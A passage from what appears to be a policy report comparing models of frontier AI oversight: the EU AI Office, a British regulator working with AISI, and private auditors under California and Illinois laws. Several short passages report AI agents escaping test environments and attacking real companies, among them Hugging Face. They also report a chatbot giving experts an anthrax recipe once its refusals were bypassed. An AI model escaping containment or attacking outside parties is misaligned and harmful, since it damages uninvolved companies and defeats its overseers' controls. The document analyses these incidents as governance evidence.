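The requests followed several serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their software attacked other companies during tests, although nobody had planned the attacks (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

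The Commission does not appear to have gone beyond requests as of early December. There are no public reports of a formal evaluation under Article 92, a required measure or a fine. Four months is a short time for such an investigation, and companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the law. So far, the EU example shows what powers a merged body can have, but very little about how well it would test a model and act on the results.

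### Staff and bought-in testing

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit therefore has roughly 20 to 40 technical staff, while AISI has over 100 and does no enforcement work. Drawing on Politico's reporting, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* put the whole unit at 37 people just before enforcement began.

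The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Blair and Hague had warned that a laboratory without a technical expert in charge would probably fail. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing, which may partly make up for his lack of experience in the field.

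The EU AI Office has difficulty recruiting. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, says very few AI specialists are European nationals. The best of them often move to the United States for higher pay or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. The office has started recruiting 40 contract staff, including lawyers and paralegals as well as technologists, according to Forkast. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the safety unit's current staff.

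The office therefore buys some of its testing from outside. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and manipulation. That is small compared with AISI's annual budget. The office also relies on developers to arrange some testing. Virkkunen said that evaluation was becoming harder as models advanced, and that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how outside evaluators should do it.

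### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

The Commission has tried a similar arrangement under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large online platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. In April 2023 it opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), based mainly in Seville, to support the law. ECAT's researchers study how recommendation systems and other algorithms behave, and help the Commission's enforcement staff interpret what companies submit. ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, while the enforcement staff work in a separate department of the Commission.

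The European Commission tested TikTok's tools as part of a case under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show. In May 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's archive broke the law because it left out information about what the advertisements contained, who paid for them and which users they targeted. Its evidence also included company documents and interviews with experts. TikTok offered to improve the archive, and in December 2025 the Commission made the company's promises binding. Technical tests of platforms are part of the job of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), but the public account of the case did not separate ECAT's work from that of the enforcement staff.

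Getting from the preliminary finding to binding promises took about seven months, even though the technical question was fairly easy, since anyone can search a public archive and see what is missing. There is no equally simple way to show that a model could help someone make a pathogen, or that a company's safeguards would prevent it.

### Who checks the tests

A merged body has to judge whether its own tests are good enough. Suppose the AI Office tested whether a model could help people make biological weapons, found that it gave little help, and left it on the market. If outside scientists then said the test was too weak, the officials responsible for reopening the case would be colleagues of the people who designed the test. All of them would have a reason to defend it. An office preparing to fine a company might be equally slow to doubt a test that supported its case.

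Supporters of a merged body can reply that separation would not solve this. A regulator without its own scientists cannot tell a good test from a bad one, so it would have to trust the laboratory. If it hired enough scientists to check the laboratory's work, it would be building a second laboratory when the EU already struggles to staff one. If Blair and Hague's premise is right, the people who understand why a test is failing are also best placed to change the rule that depends on it. People outside the merged body can check its work instead.

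EU law provides some of these checks. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company's outside technical experts can normally read the Commission's evidence in full, under strict confidentiality rules, and look for mistakes in the tests. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These checks work much better against an office that is too harsh than one that is too lenient. A company facing a fine of billions of euros will pay experts to challenge the test, but it will not appeal when the office wrongly decides that its model is safe. The scientific panel could issue an alert in that case, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel through which employees of AI companies can report violations.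 Both the alert and the report would go to the AI Office, which would have to decide whether its own test had missed something.

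## The case for a separate regulator served by the institute

Officials who run a test and also act on its result have a reason to defend the test. One remedy is to have somebody else act on the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British group that researches data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator in July 2026, and in November a House of Commons committee proposed one separate from AISI.

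### Finding a risk and preventing it

The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks AISI has built world-class technical capacity, but objects that it depends on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, so Britain can identify a risk without being able to prevent it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that can make developers open their models to testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when somebody identifies a harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

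The power to set release conditions would go further than EU law, which lets developers release a model without prior approval. A British regulator could require, for example, that a model's safeguards withstand a week of expert attack before anyone can buy access to it.

In August 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute listed five tests for any British AI law. They included who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have to intervene. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reported that the institute wanted to bring AI into line with aviation and pharmaceuticals. In those industries, the manufacturer has to show that a product is safe before selling it.

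### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry on 13 October 2026. It first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet about their concerns.

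The companies told MPs they would not release unsafe models. But, as the Society for Computers & Law noted, each company applies its own safety threshold and judges whether its own models meet it. Two companies could both keep their word and still release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

Five weeks after that hearing, the committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The table lists them alongside the changes the committee wants.

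| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers set the limits and answer to Parliament for them |
| No statutory power to access models | Meaningful access for independent evaluators |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A regulator that can require it |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | A regulator that can pause high-risk training and testing |
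| No compulsory safety evidence before release | Developers must substantiate their safety claims, and reassess a system after material changes |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop unsafe development or deployment | A regulator that can delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards for such releases |
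| Inadequate liability and redress | Clear responsibility across the supply chain and ways for people to get redress |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for reporting concerns |

A law that only gave AISI the right to test every frontier model would close the second gap but leave most of the others open. This helps explain why the committee asked for a regulator as well as better access for testers.

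The committee also wants safeguards to apply while developers are still building a system. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and attacked the company Hugging Face. A regulator that could only control releases would have had no authority over that test.

The committee's economic argument is that businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. Using OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It also hopes Britain can export AI assurance, the service of checking AI systems for others. The £400 billion forecast does not measure how much of the gain depends on regulation.

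### Why the committee keeps AISI separate

Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements.

The main argument for a separate regulator is accountability. Scientists can estimate how much easier a model would make a cyber attack, but their training does not equip them to judge how much extra risk the public should accept in return for a more useful product. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants elected ministers to make that judgment because Parliament can hold them to account.

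The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's status as a trusted, independent technical body. It also attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and argues for protecting both. It proposes a non-regulatory AISI at arm's length from ministers, and a narrow law on frontier safety that leaves technical decisions, such as thresholds and levels of model access, until later. Blair, the think tank's founder, had favoured combining research and regulation more closely when he and Hague proposed Sentinel in 2023.

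In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broader oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). Such a body would deal with many businesses that build on other companies' models. A regulator for frontier developers alone could be much smaller, because it would supervise only a handful of companies.

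### The 2025 proposal for a principles-based regulator

In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) proposed a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. All three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Under principles-based regulation, the law states a result that companies must achieve, such as controlling serious risks before release, and lets them choose how to achieve it. A rule that required a particular test might be out of date within months. However, companies know less about what will satisfy a principles-based regulator, and the regulator needs enough expertise to judge methods it did not prescribe.

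Oliver Ritchie later explained that existing regulators would still oversee how businesses use AI, while a new regulator would oversee the most powerful models and AISI would stay separate from it. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, he bases the new regulator's work on voluntary principles that most frontier developers accepted at a summit in Seoul. The developers promised to identify and manage risks, including by testing models before deployment, and to tell governments how they had done so. Ritchie would make those promises enforceable.

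Ritchie compares regulating AI to road safety, where the law covers both how people drive and whether cars have seatbelts. If the government wants models to resist users who try to break their safeguards, it can require this of the few companies that build the models, instead of the thousands of businesses that use them and cannot change them. He adds that only developers can prevent some harms, such as a model evading human control.

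Mark Harper, a Conservative peer, opposed a single AI regulator in a House of Lords debate in June 2026. He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He also praised AISI, which his party had set up. Ritchie agrees with Harper that sector regulators work well for some issues, but they disagree about models that are dangerous before any bank or hospital uses them. Harper's approach would need an existing regulator to take responsibility for those models.

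Ritchie also thinks a regulator would give Britain more control over foreign companies. Anthropic chose which businesses could use Mythos early to prepare their defences, and he would have given that decision to a regulator accountable to Parliament. When the US government later blocked non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable model, Britain had no say. A British regulator would have helped little in either case, because it could keep a model out of Britain but could hardly force an American company to supply one or overrule the American government.

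### The bill promised since 2024

Labour began promising a law before it won power. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then in opposition, planned a statutory code that would require AI companies to share test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Before that summer's general election, the Commons science committee told the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed. Computer Weekly reported that the committee was also worried by claims that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at Bletchley Park.

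Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, contained a similar commitment. Neither the speech nor its briefing notes explained what the law would require.

The government told the science committee that it agreed AI-specific legislation was necessary and would "shortly" consult on its proposals. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, which may be what ControlAI had in mind when it claimed that ministers had agreed to make AISI a statutory body. The stated aim, however, was to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

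The government did not introduce the bill. In June 2025 the minister Chris Bryant told MPs only that the government would introduce its proposals as soon as it had some, according to Hansard. Two months later it was still preparing to consult. When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Kanishka Narayan repeated the ministers' 2025 answer that AI should be regulated at the point of use. He described AISI's job as building evidence for government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 left out AI legislation, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) reported.

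Parliament did grant ministers a narrower power. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets them make rules about illegal AI-generated content and about AI services used to commit certain serious online offences. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) says that the minister must report on progress by 31 December. According to the House of Commons Library's *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), ministers had not used the power by mid-October. The power might cover a chatbot that produces illegal images, but Parliament did not design it to block a model's release because of AISI's findings.

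The summer's incidents brought more demands for action. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to create an emergency power to shut down a malfunctioning model. The government rejected the amendment, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent its misuse elsewhere. Officials were still considering "targeted interventions" against the most serious risks, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

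The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it had no government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to progress.

Part of the difficulty is disagreement inside the government. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The break-up of the technology department probably added to the delay, although the bill was already two years late by September. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted that month that parts of the department still had no new home.

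The government does not appear to have replied formally to *Guardrails for growth* by early December. Governments normally answer select committees within two months, in this case by mid-January 2027. On 30 November, Andy Burnham discussed AI with another parliamentary committee and proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's published account of the discussion did not mention a British regulator. Less than a fortnight earlier, the business committee had warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

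### From a finding to a decision

Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. AISI's experts get past the model's safeguards in a day. The developer thinks the safeguards are good enough and plans to release the model in three weeks.

The regulator first has to learn of the finding. Under the committee's plan, AISI's evidence helps ministers set general limits. The regulator can also require independent verification of a developer's claims about a particular model, but a private evaluator might do that work. The Society for Computers & Law's detailed account of the plan does not say whether AISI would have to report what it found. Ritchie's plan would strictly limit the information passing between the two bodies, so AISI might know about the danger and be unable to tell the regulator.

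If the finding does reach the regulator, the regulator can delay or prohibit the release. Its task is fairly simple if ministers have already set a limit, for example that no company may release a model with this ability unless its safeguards survive a specified attack. If nobody foresaw the ability, the regulator must either use its own judgment or go back to ministers. The committee wants ministers to set the limits, while the Ada Lovelace Institute would have the regulator set release conditions. Both can be done if ministers set the general limit and the regulator applies it to each model, but that doesn't settle who decides when no limit applies.

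Neither Ritchie's essay nor the Society's account gives a standard of proof. The developer in this case might argue that AISI attacked a simulated network, and that defenders of a real one would have noticed the intrusion. If the regulator had to show that serious harm was more likely than not, it could lose. If it needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion, it could probably stop the release. The committee's demand that developers substantiate their safety claims suggests another approach, in which the regulator would only have to show that the developer's evidence was inadequate. A law could also set a lower standard for a short pause than for a ban.

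The deadline is also undecided. Three weeks would be short, since the EU AI Office has two weeks just to decide whether to act on an alert from its scientific panel, and Britain's competition regulator has up to 40 working days for its first look at a merger. The law would therefore need to specify what happens while the regulator decides. A developer that may release its model unless it receives an order gains from every delay, while one that must wait for approval could lose a great deal of money if the regulator is slow. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and copy, the regulator has to decide before release because nobody can reliably recall the copies.

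An order would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. The developer could release the model everywhere except Britain, and a hacker abroad could then use it against a British company. Ritchie accepts that this weakens the case for national rules against the gravest international dangers. He replies that Britain can still keep out a model that harms its own users, for example by starting sexual conversations with children, and that acting first would strengthen Britain's position in international talks.

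The committee thinks companies, the public and Parliament should know what right of challenge exists, but the Society's account does not name an appeal body. If the law provided no right of appeal, a developer could ask the High Court for judicial review. The judge would consider whether the regulator had acted lawfully and rationally, but would not normally decide whether the model was safe. Parliament could instead let a specialist tribunal reconsider the whole decision. That would test the evidence more thoroughly, but the tribunal would need technical experts and a way to examine AISI's attack methods in secret. AISI's scientists might also have to defend their work against the developer's lawyers.

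### Whether companies would see AISI as an enforcer

That prospect revives the worry that companies will tell AISI less if its findings can count against them, whichever body signs the order.

Ritchie takes this objection seriously but thinks separate bodies and strict limits on sharing information would answer it. He says financial services solved a similar problem decades ago, although he does not explain how. He also points out that companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to the Competition and Markets Authority or Ofcom. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since neither regulator decides whether a company may release a frontier model.

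Separating formal tests from AISI's other work could ease the conflict between confidentiality and enforcement. The regulator would order a test before release, AISI would run it, and the developer would know from the start that the regulator could use the result for enforcement. AISI would keep its research discussions with companies confidential, perhaps with an exception for immediate danger. Developers would be guarded during the formal test, but the law would guarantee access to the model, so the test would depend less on their goodwill. Companies would still have to trust AISI's scientists to keep what they learned in one role out of the other.

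Ritchie argues that voluntary testing also gives companies a reason to avoid bad news. If AISI tells a developer about a new danger and the developer releases the model anyway, people harmed by the model might sue for negligence and use the warning as evidence. He expects companies to become less willing to share models as the models become more dangerous.

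## The case for leaving testing to evaluators outside government

A separate regulator needs someone to test models, but the tester doesn't have to work for the state. Private firms and non-profits already test frontier models, and some people would leave most of the testing to them. Supporters of this approach think outsiders can hire better and check one another, and they worry about what government testing could become.

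### Hiring and second opinions

A private evaluator can pay whatever salaries its clients or donors will support, while a state laboratory has to follow a public pay system and cannot match what AI companies offer. The private evaluator can also raise money from investors when demand grows, without waiting for the next government budget.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, focus more on investment than on salaries. They argue that overseeing AI will require new technology, such as software that searches for ways around a model's safeguards, and that the public sector is unlikely to build it. AISI is a partial counterexample, since its red team has used such software. But AISI is unusually well funded, and a government that spends as little as the United States does on CAISI would find such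 work harder.

Outside evaluators also bring variety to testing. If a country has only one laboratory and it misses a weakness, nobody else may find it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a growing group of outside evaluators. METR measures how well models carry out substantial general tasks, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that outside assessors should confirm that a company's tests are sound, try independent methods and add capacity.

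But these groups specialise, so a developer that hires all of them may still get only one opinion on each danger. They can check one another only if two of them test the same model for the same danger, and somebody has to pay for the second test.

### Voluntary review as a hidden licence

In August 2026 the Trump administration told a few technology companies that it would not publish its new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plan a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done.

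A statutory licence normally comes with published conditions and some right of appeal. A company may submit to a "voluntary" review because it fears offending a government that buys its products and can restrict its exports. It then has the burden of a licence without those protections. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the meeting might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework.

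Britain has so far avoided this because developers can refuse AISI's tests. Thierer's complaint is mostly about secrecy and discretion, which a government could reduce by publishing its criteria and putting them into law. Moving the tests to private firms would not be enough, because a government that secretly decided which firms' reports to accept could put just as much pressure on developers.

### Regulatory markets

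Hadfield and Clark would have the state license the testers. They proposed an early version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that the usual remedy, leaving the details to industry standards bodies, lets private engineers decide questions of value, such as what counts as unfair discrimination, without being accountable to voters.

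A regulatory market would work like this:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several in each field.
3. Every company that the scheme covers must buy the services of one of them, but it may choose which, and may switch.
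4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, tests and monitors the company, and can fine it if the government has authorised this.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a private regulator that falls short.

A private regulator could hold licences in many countries, and governments could agree to recognise one another's results. A developer might then face one demanding test instead of a dozen similar ones. National laboratories would find this hard to arrange. Clark's employer would be one of the private regulators' customers, so he has an interest in how the market works.

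Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because the government would set the required level of protection for all of them. The scheme therefore depends on whether the government can measure protection. If officials cannot tell a thorough test from a cursory one, developers have a strong incentive to buy whichever is cheaper.

A government can compare private regulators most easily where accidents are common. It can count car crashes, for example, and see whether one regulator's clients have more of them than another's. Hadfield and Clark apply their regulatory model to frontier AI, using the example of red-teaming to prevent the misuse of AI models for biological weapons. Nobody can compare two private regulators by counting biological attacks, because such attacks are very rare and the purpose of red-teaming is to prevent them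 all.

The government would need a substitute, such as a test score. China already uses scores for generative AI. According to Hadfield and Clark, its standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. But the chatbot that gave AISI's experts a recipe for anthrax had first refused their direct requests, so a model could do well on a fixed list of questions and still be unsafe.

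Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need the expertise to evaluate outcomes, and suggest that officials might test a private regulator's systems by attacking them. Doing this for frontier models would require an organization very like AISI.

The market also needs enough customers to keep several private regulators in business, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If three private regulators split six clients equally, a regulator that lost one client would lose half its income.

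### What California and Illinois enacted

In 2026 California and Illinois both gave private auditors an official role, though neither state has created a full regulatory market. The table describes the laws as signed, based on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
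|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | State designation of expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" | A public register of AI auditors | A yearly audit of large frontier developers |
| Must developers hire an auditor? | No | No, but only registered auditors may carry out audits that the law covers | Yes |
| Timing | State agency sets criteria by January 2028 | Register by January 2029 | Audits from January 2028 |
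| Payment | The assessed company may pay market rates, whatever the result | The auditor may accept reasonable pay | The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, whatever the result |
| Penalty | The agency can suspend or end a designation | The agency can remove an auditor from the register | Developer fined up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

SB 813 was originally much closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, as the source of the bill. Under the 2025 versions, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models. A developer whose certified model hurt somebody could have used the certificate as a defence in court. Legislators first weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and then removed the presumption.

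A later version of SB 813 would have required a state commission to write both minimum standards and "advanced safety standards", according to a California State Assembly analysis. That requirement was also dropped, and the governor signed the remaining bill on 9 September (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

Dropping the legal defence protected people who might sue after a lax auditor certified a dangerous model. It also removed the main benefit developers would have gained from volunteering. Developers may still want a designated auditor's report to reassure customers or insurers.

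AB 1405 bars auditors from auditing their own work and, for 12 months, from assigning a company's former employee to audit matters that person was responsible for there. Each report must list the gaps in the auditor's evidence and access, which would help a regulator judge how far to trust the report. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The signed law bars them only from seeking one while they are working on the audit, so they could join the company soon afterward.

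Illinois' SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, do not require them. The audit requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

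However, the Illinois audit is about compliance. The developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, and the auditor reports whether the developer has met its legal duties and how good its internal controls are. A company with lax thresholds could pass, and the audit happens only once a year, however many models the company releases. AB 1405 similarly defines the audits it covers as checks on the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. None of the three laws obliges a developer to let an outsider test a model before release, so they do not replace AISI's work.

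### Federally funded research centres

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed that the federal government use outside assessors that take no money from developers. Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and the position to catch a mistake.

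Liu wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres, which work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the companies whose models they would assess. They also already have secure buildings and technical staff.

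Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud computing services, in which independent assessors examine a service before officials authorise it. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. That would answer part of Thierer's complaint, because a company could at least read the conditions it had to meet.

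The plan removes the developers' financial influence on the tester but not the government's. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already funds much of their work. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and they would save time. But a centre that relied on the department for most of its income might hesitate to say that one of the department's agencies had classified a model wrongly.

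### Who pays and who can dismiss the evaluator

In most private arrangements, the developer pays the evaluator. All three state laws allow this, and both SB 813 and the Illinois law forbid payments that depend on the result. That ban rules out the most direct kind of pressure, but it does not stop an evaluator from being lenient with a client in the hope of further work.

Financial auditing has had the same problem. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001, earned more in 2000 from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. The Illinois law forbids the developer and the auditor to have a "financial interest" in each other, which clearly covers shares but may not cover a large consulting contract. AB 1405 is better because it also covers business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

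A developer can also get rid of an evaluator without formally dismissing it. Illinois requires a developer to retain an auditor every year, but its audit rules do not require the developer to keep the same one or explain a change. An evaluator that works by invitation is in an even weaker position, since the developer can choose not to invite it again. AISI can lose access to a model in the same way, but it would not lose income, because its budget comes from the Treasury.

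The state could break the link by collecting the money and choosing the evaluator itself. In Illinois, SB 315 already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering the law. Legislators could add the cost of audits to that charge and let a public agency assign the auditors. Companies would then have less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but they would also lose the freedom to choose and switch auditors, which Hadfield and Clark rely on to keep private regulators efficient.

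### How safely outsiders can test

Evaluators learn more if they can see more of a model, but every extra tester with deep access is another possible source of leaks. Hurel and her colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied this problem through three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project.

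Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With "black-box" access, testers send questions and read the answers. "Grey-box" access shows them some of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access gives them everything, including the weights and training data. The study identifies seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
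- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the test should have ended

Hurel and colleagues found that developers restrict access because they fear such risks, and that evaluators then lack the information they need for a good assessment. They recommend common access levels and familiar security measures, such as giving testers only the access a test requires and ending it on a set date, and they assign each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. Security requirements bear on the argument about variety because small evaluators may be unable to afford the security that white-box testing demands. A rule that only well-protected firms could test models would leave fewer evaluators to check one another.

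The RUSI study covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government testers, so it cannot show whether a state laboratory would be safer. It also focuses on what people might do to a model or with it, although a model can itself be dangerous during testing. In 2026, models reached the systems of real companies during tests that involved Irregular.

If the simulated network in a cyber evaluation is connected to the internet, the model may attack a real company instead of the simulated target. When a developer supplies the model and a contractor supplies the test, each may assume the other has checked the connection. Their contract should therefore specify who isolates the network, who watches the model and who can stop the test.

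OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and AISI has had an incident in its own testing, so the involvement of a contractor does not show that private evaluators are more careless than other testers. But a market with many testers would have many test environments to secure. SB 813 directs the state agency to consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when deciding whether to end an auditor's designation. The agency could also require proof that a test environment is sealed before anyone runs a cyber evaluation in it. Neither California law specifies who should compensate a company that a model attacks during a test.

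### What a public laboratory would still do

If private evaluators did most of the testing, somebody would have to check how reliable they were. American clinical laboratories are checked by regularly sending them samples whose contents the organisers already know, and a laboratory that keeps getting them wrong can lose the right to do that kind of test. A public AI laboratory could do something similar, without needing a developer's permission, by training a hidden weakness into an open-weight model, sending the model to every licensed evaluator and seeing which of them found the weakness.

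A government laboratory could repeat a sample of the private tests and run the tests that depend on classified knowledge of weapons. It might be smaller than AISI, but its staff would have to be at least as skilled as the people they were checking, so the government would still face the problem of matching private salaries.

Supervising outside evaluators costs a government money even if it does no testing itself. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year registering auditors and handling complaints about them, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, but its upper end matches CAISSI's whole budget for 2026.

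Planted weaknesses would show which evaluators were competent in general, but not whether one of them had judged a particular model correctly. If two evaluators disagreed about a new model, the public laboratory would have to test that model itself, and none of the three state laws gives a public laboratory the right to do so.

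## Whether an institute without legal powers can keep access to models

Britain's AISI has no legal right to test new models either, but until the summer of 2026 its record mostly supported the view that voluntary agreements are enough. In September Anthropic launched a model that AISI had not tested, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers.

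### What developers have shared

AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, three months after its launch, according to its published list of work. That April it agreed with the American institute to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an Anthropic model in November and an OpenAI model in December.

Officials have since named other models. A minister told the Lords about Mythos and Fable in June 2026 (Hansard). The Cabinet Office cited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and The Indian Express reported the tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The table lists these models with Mythos 5.1, which AISI did not get access to.

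| Model | Developer | Date of publication or statement | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | November 2024 | Before release, with the US institute |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | Before release, with the US institute |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | A pre-release version |
| Mythos and Fable | Anthropic | June 2026 | Before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Before public release |
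| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | None at launch |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | Tests under way on 12 October |

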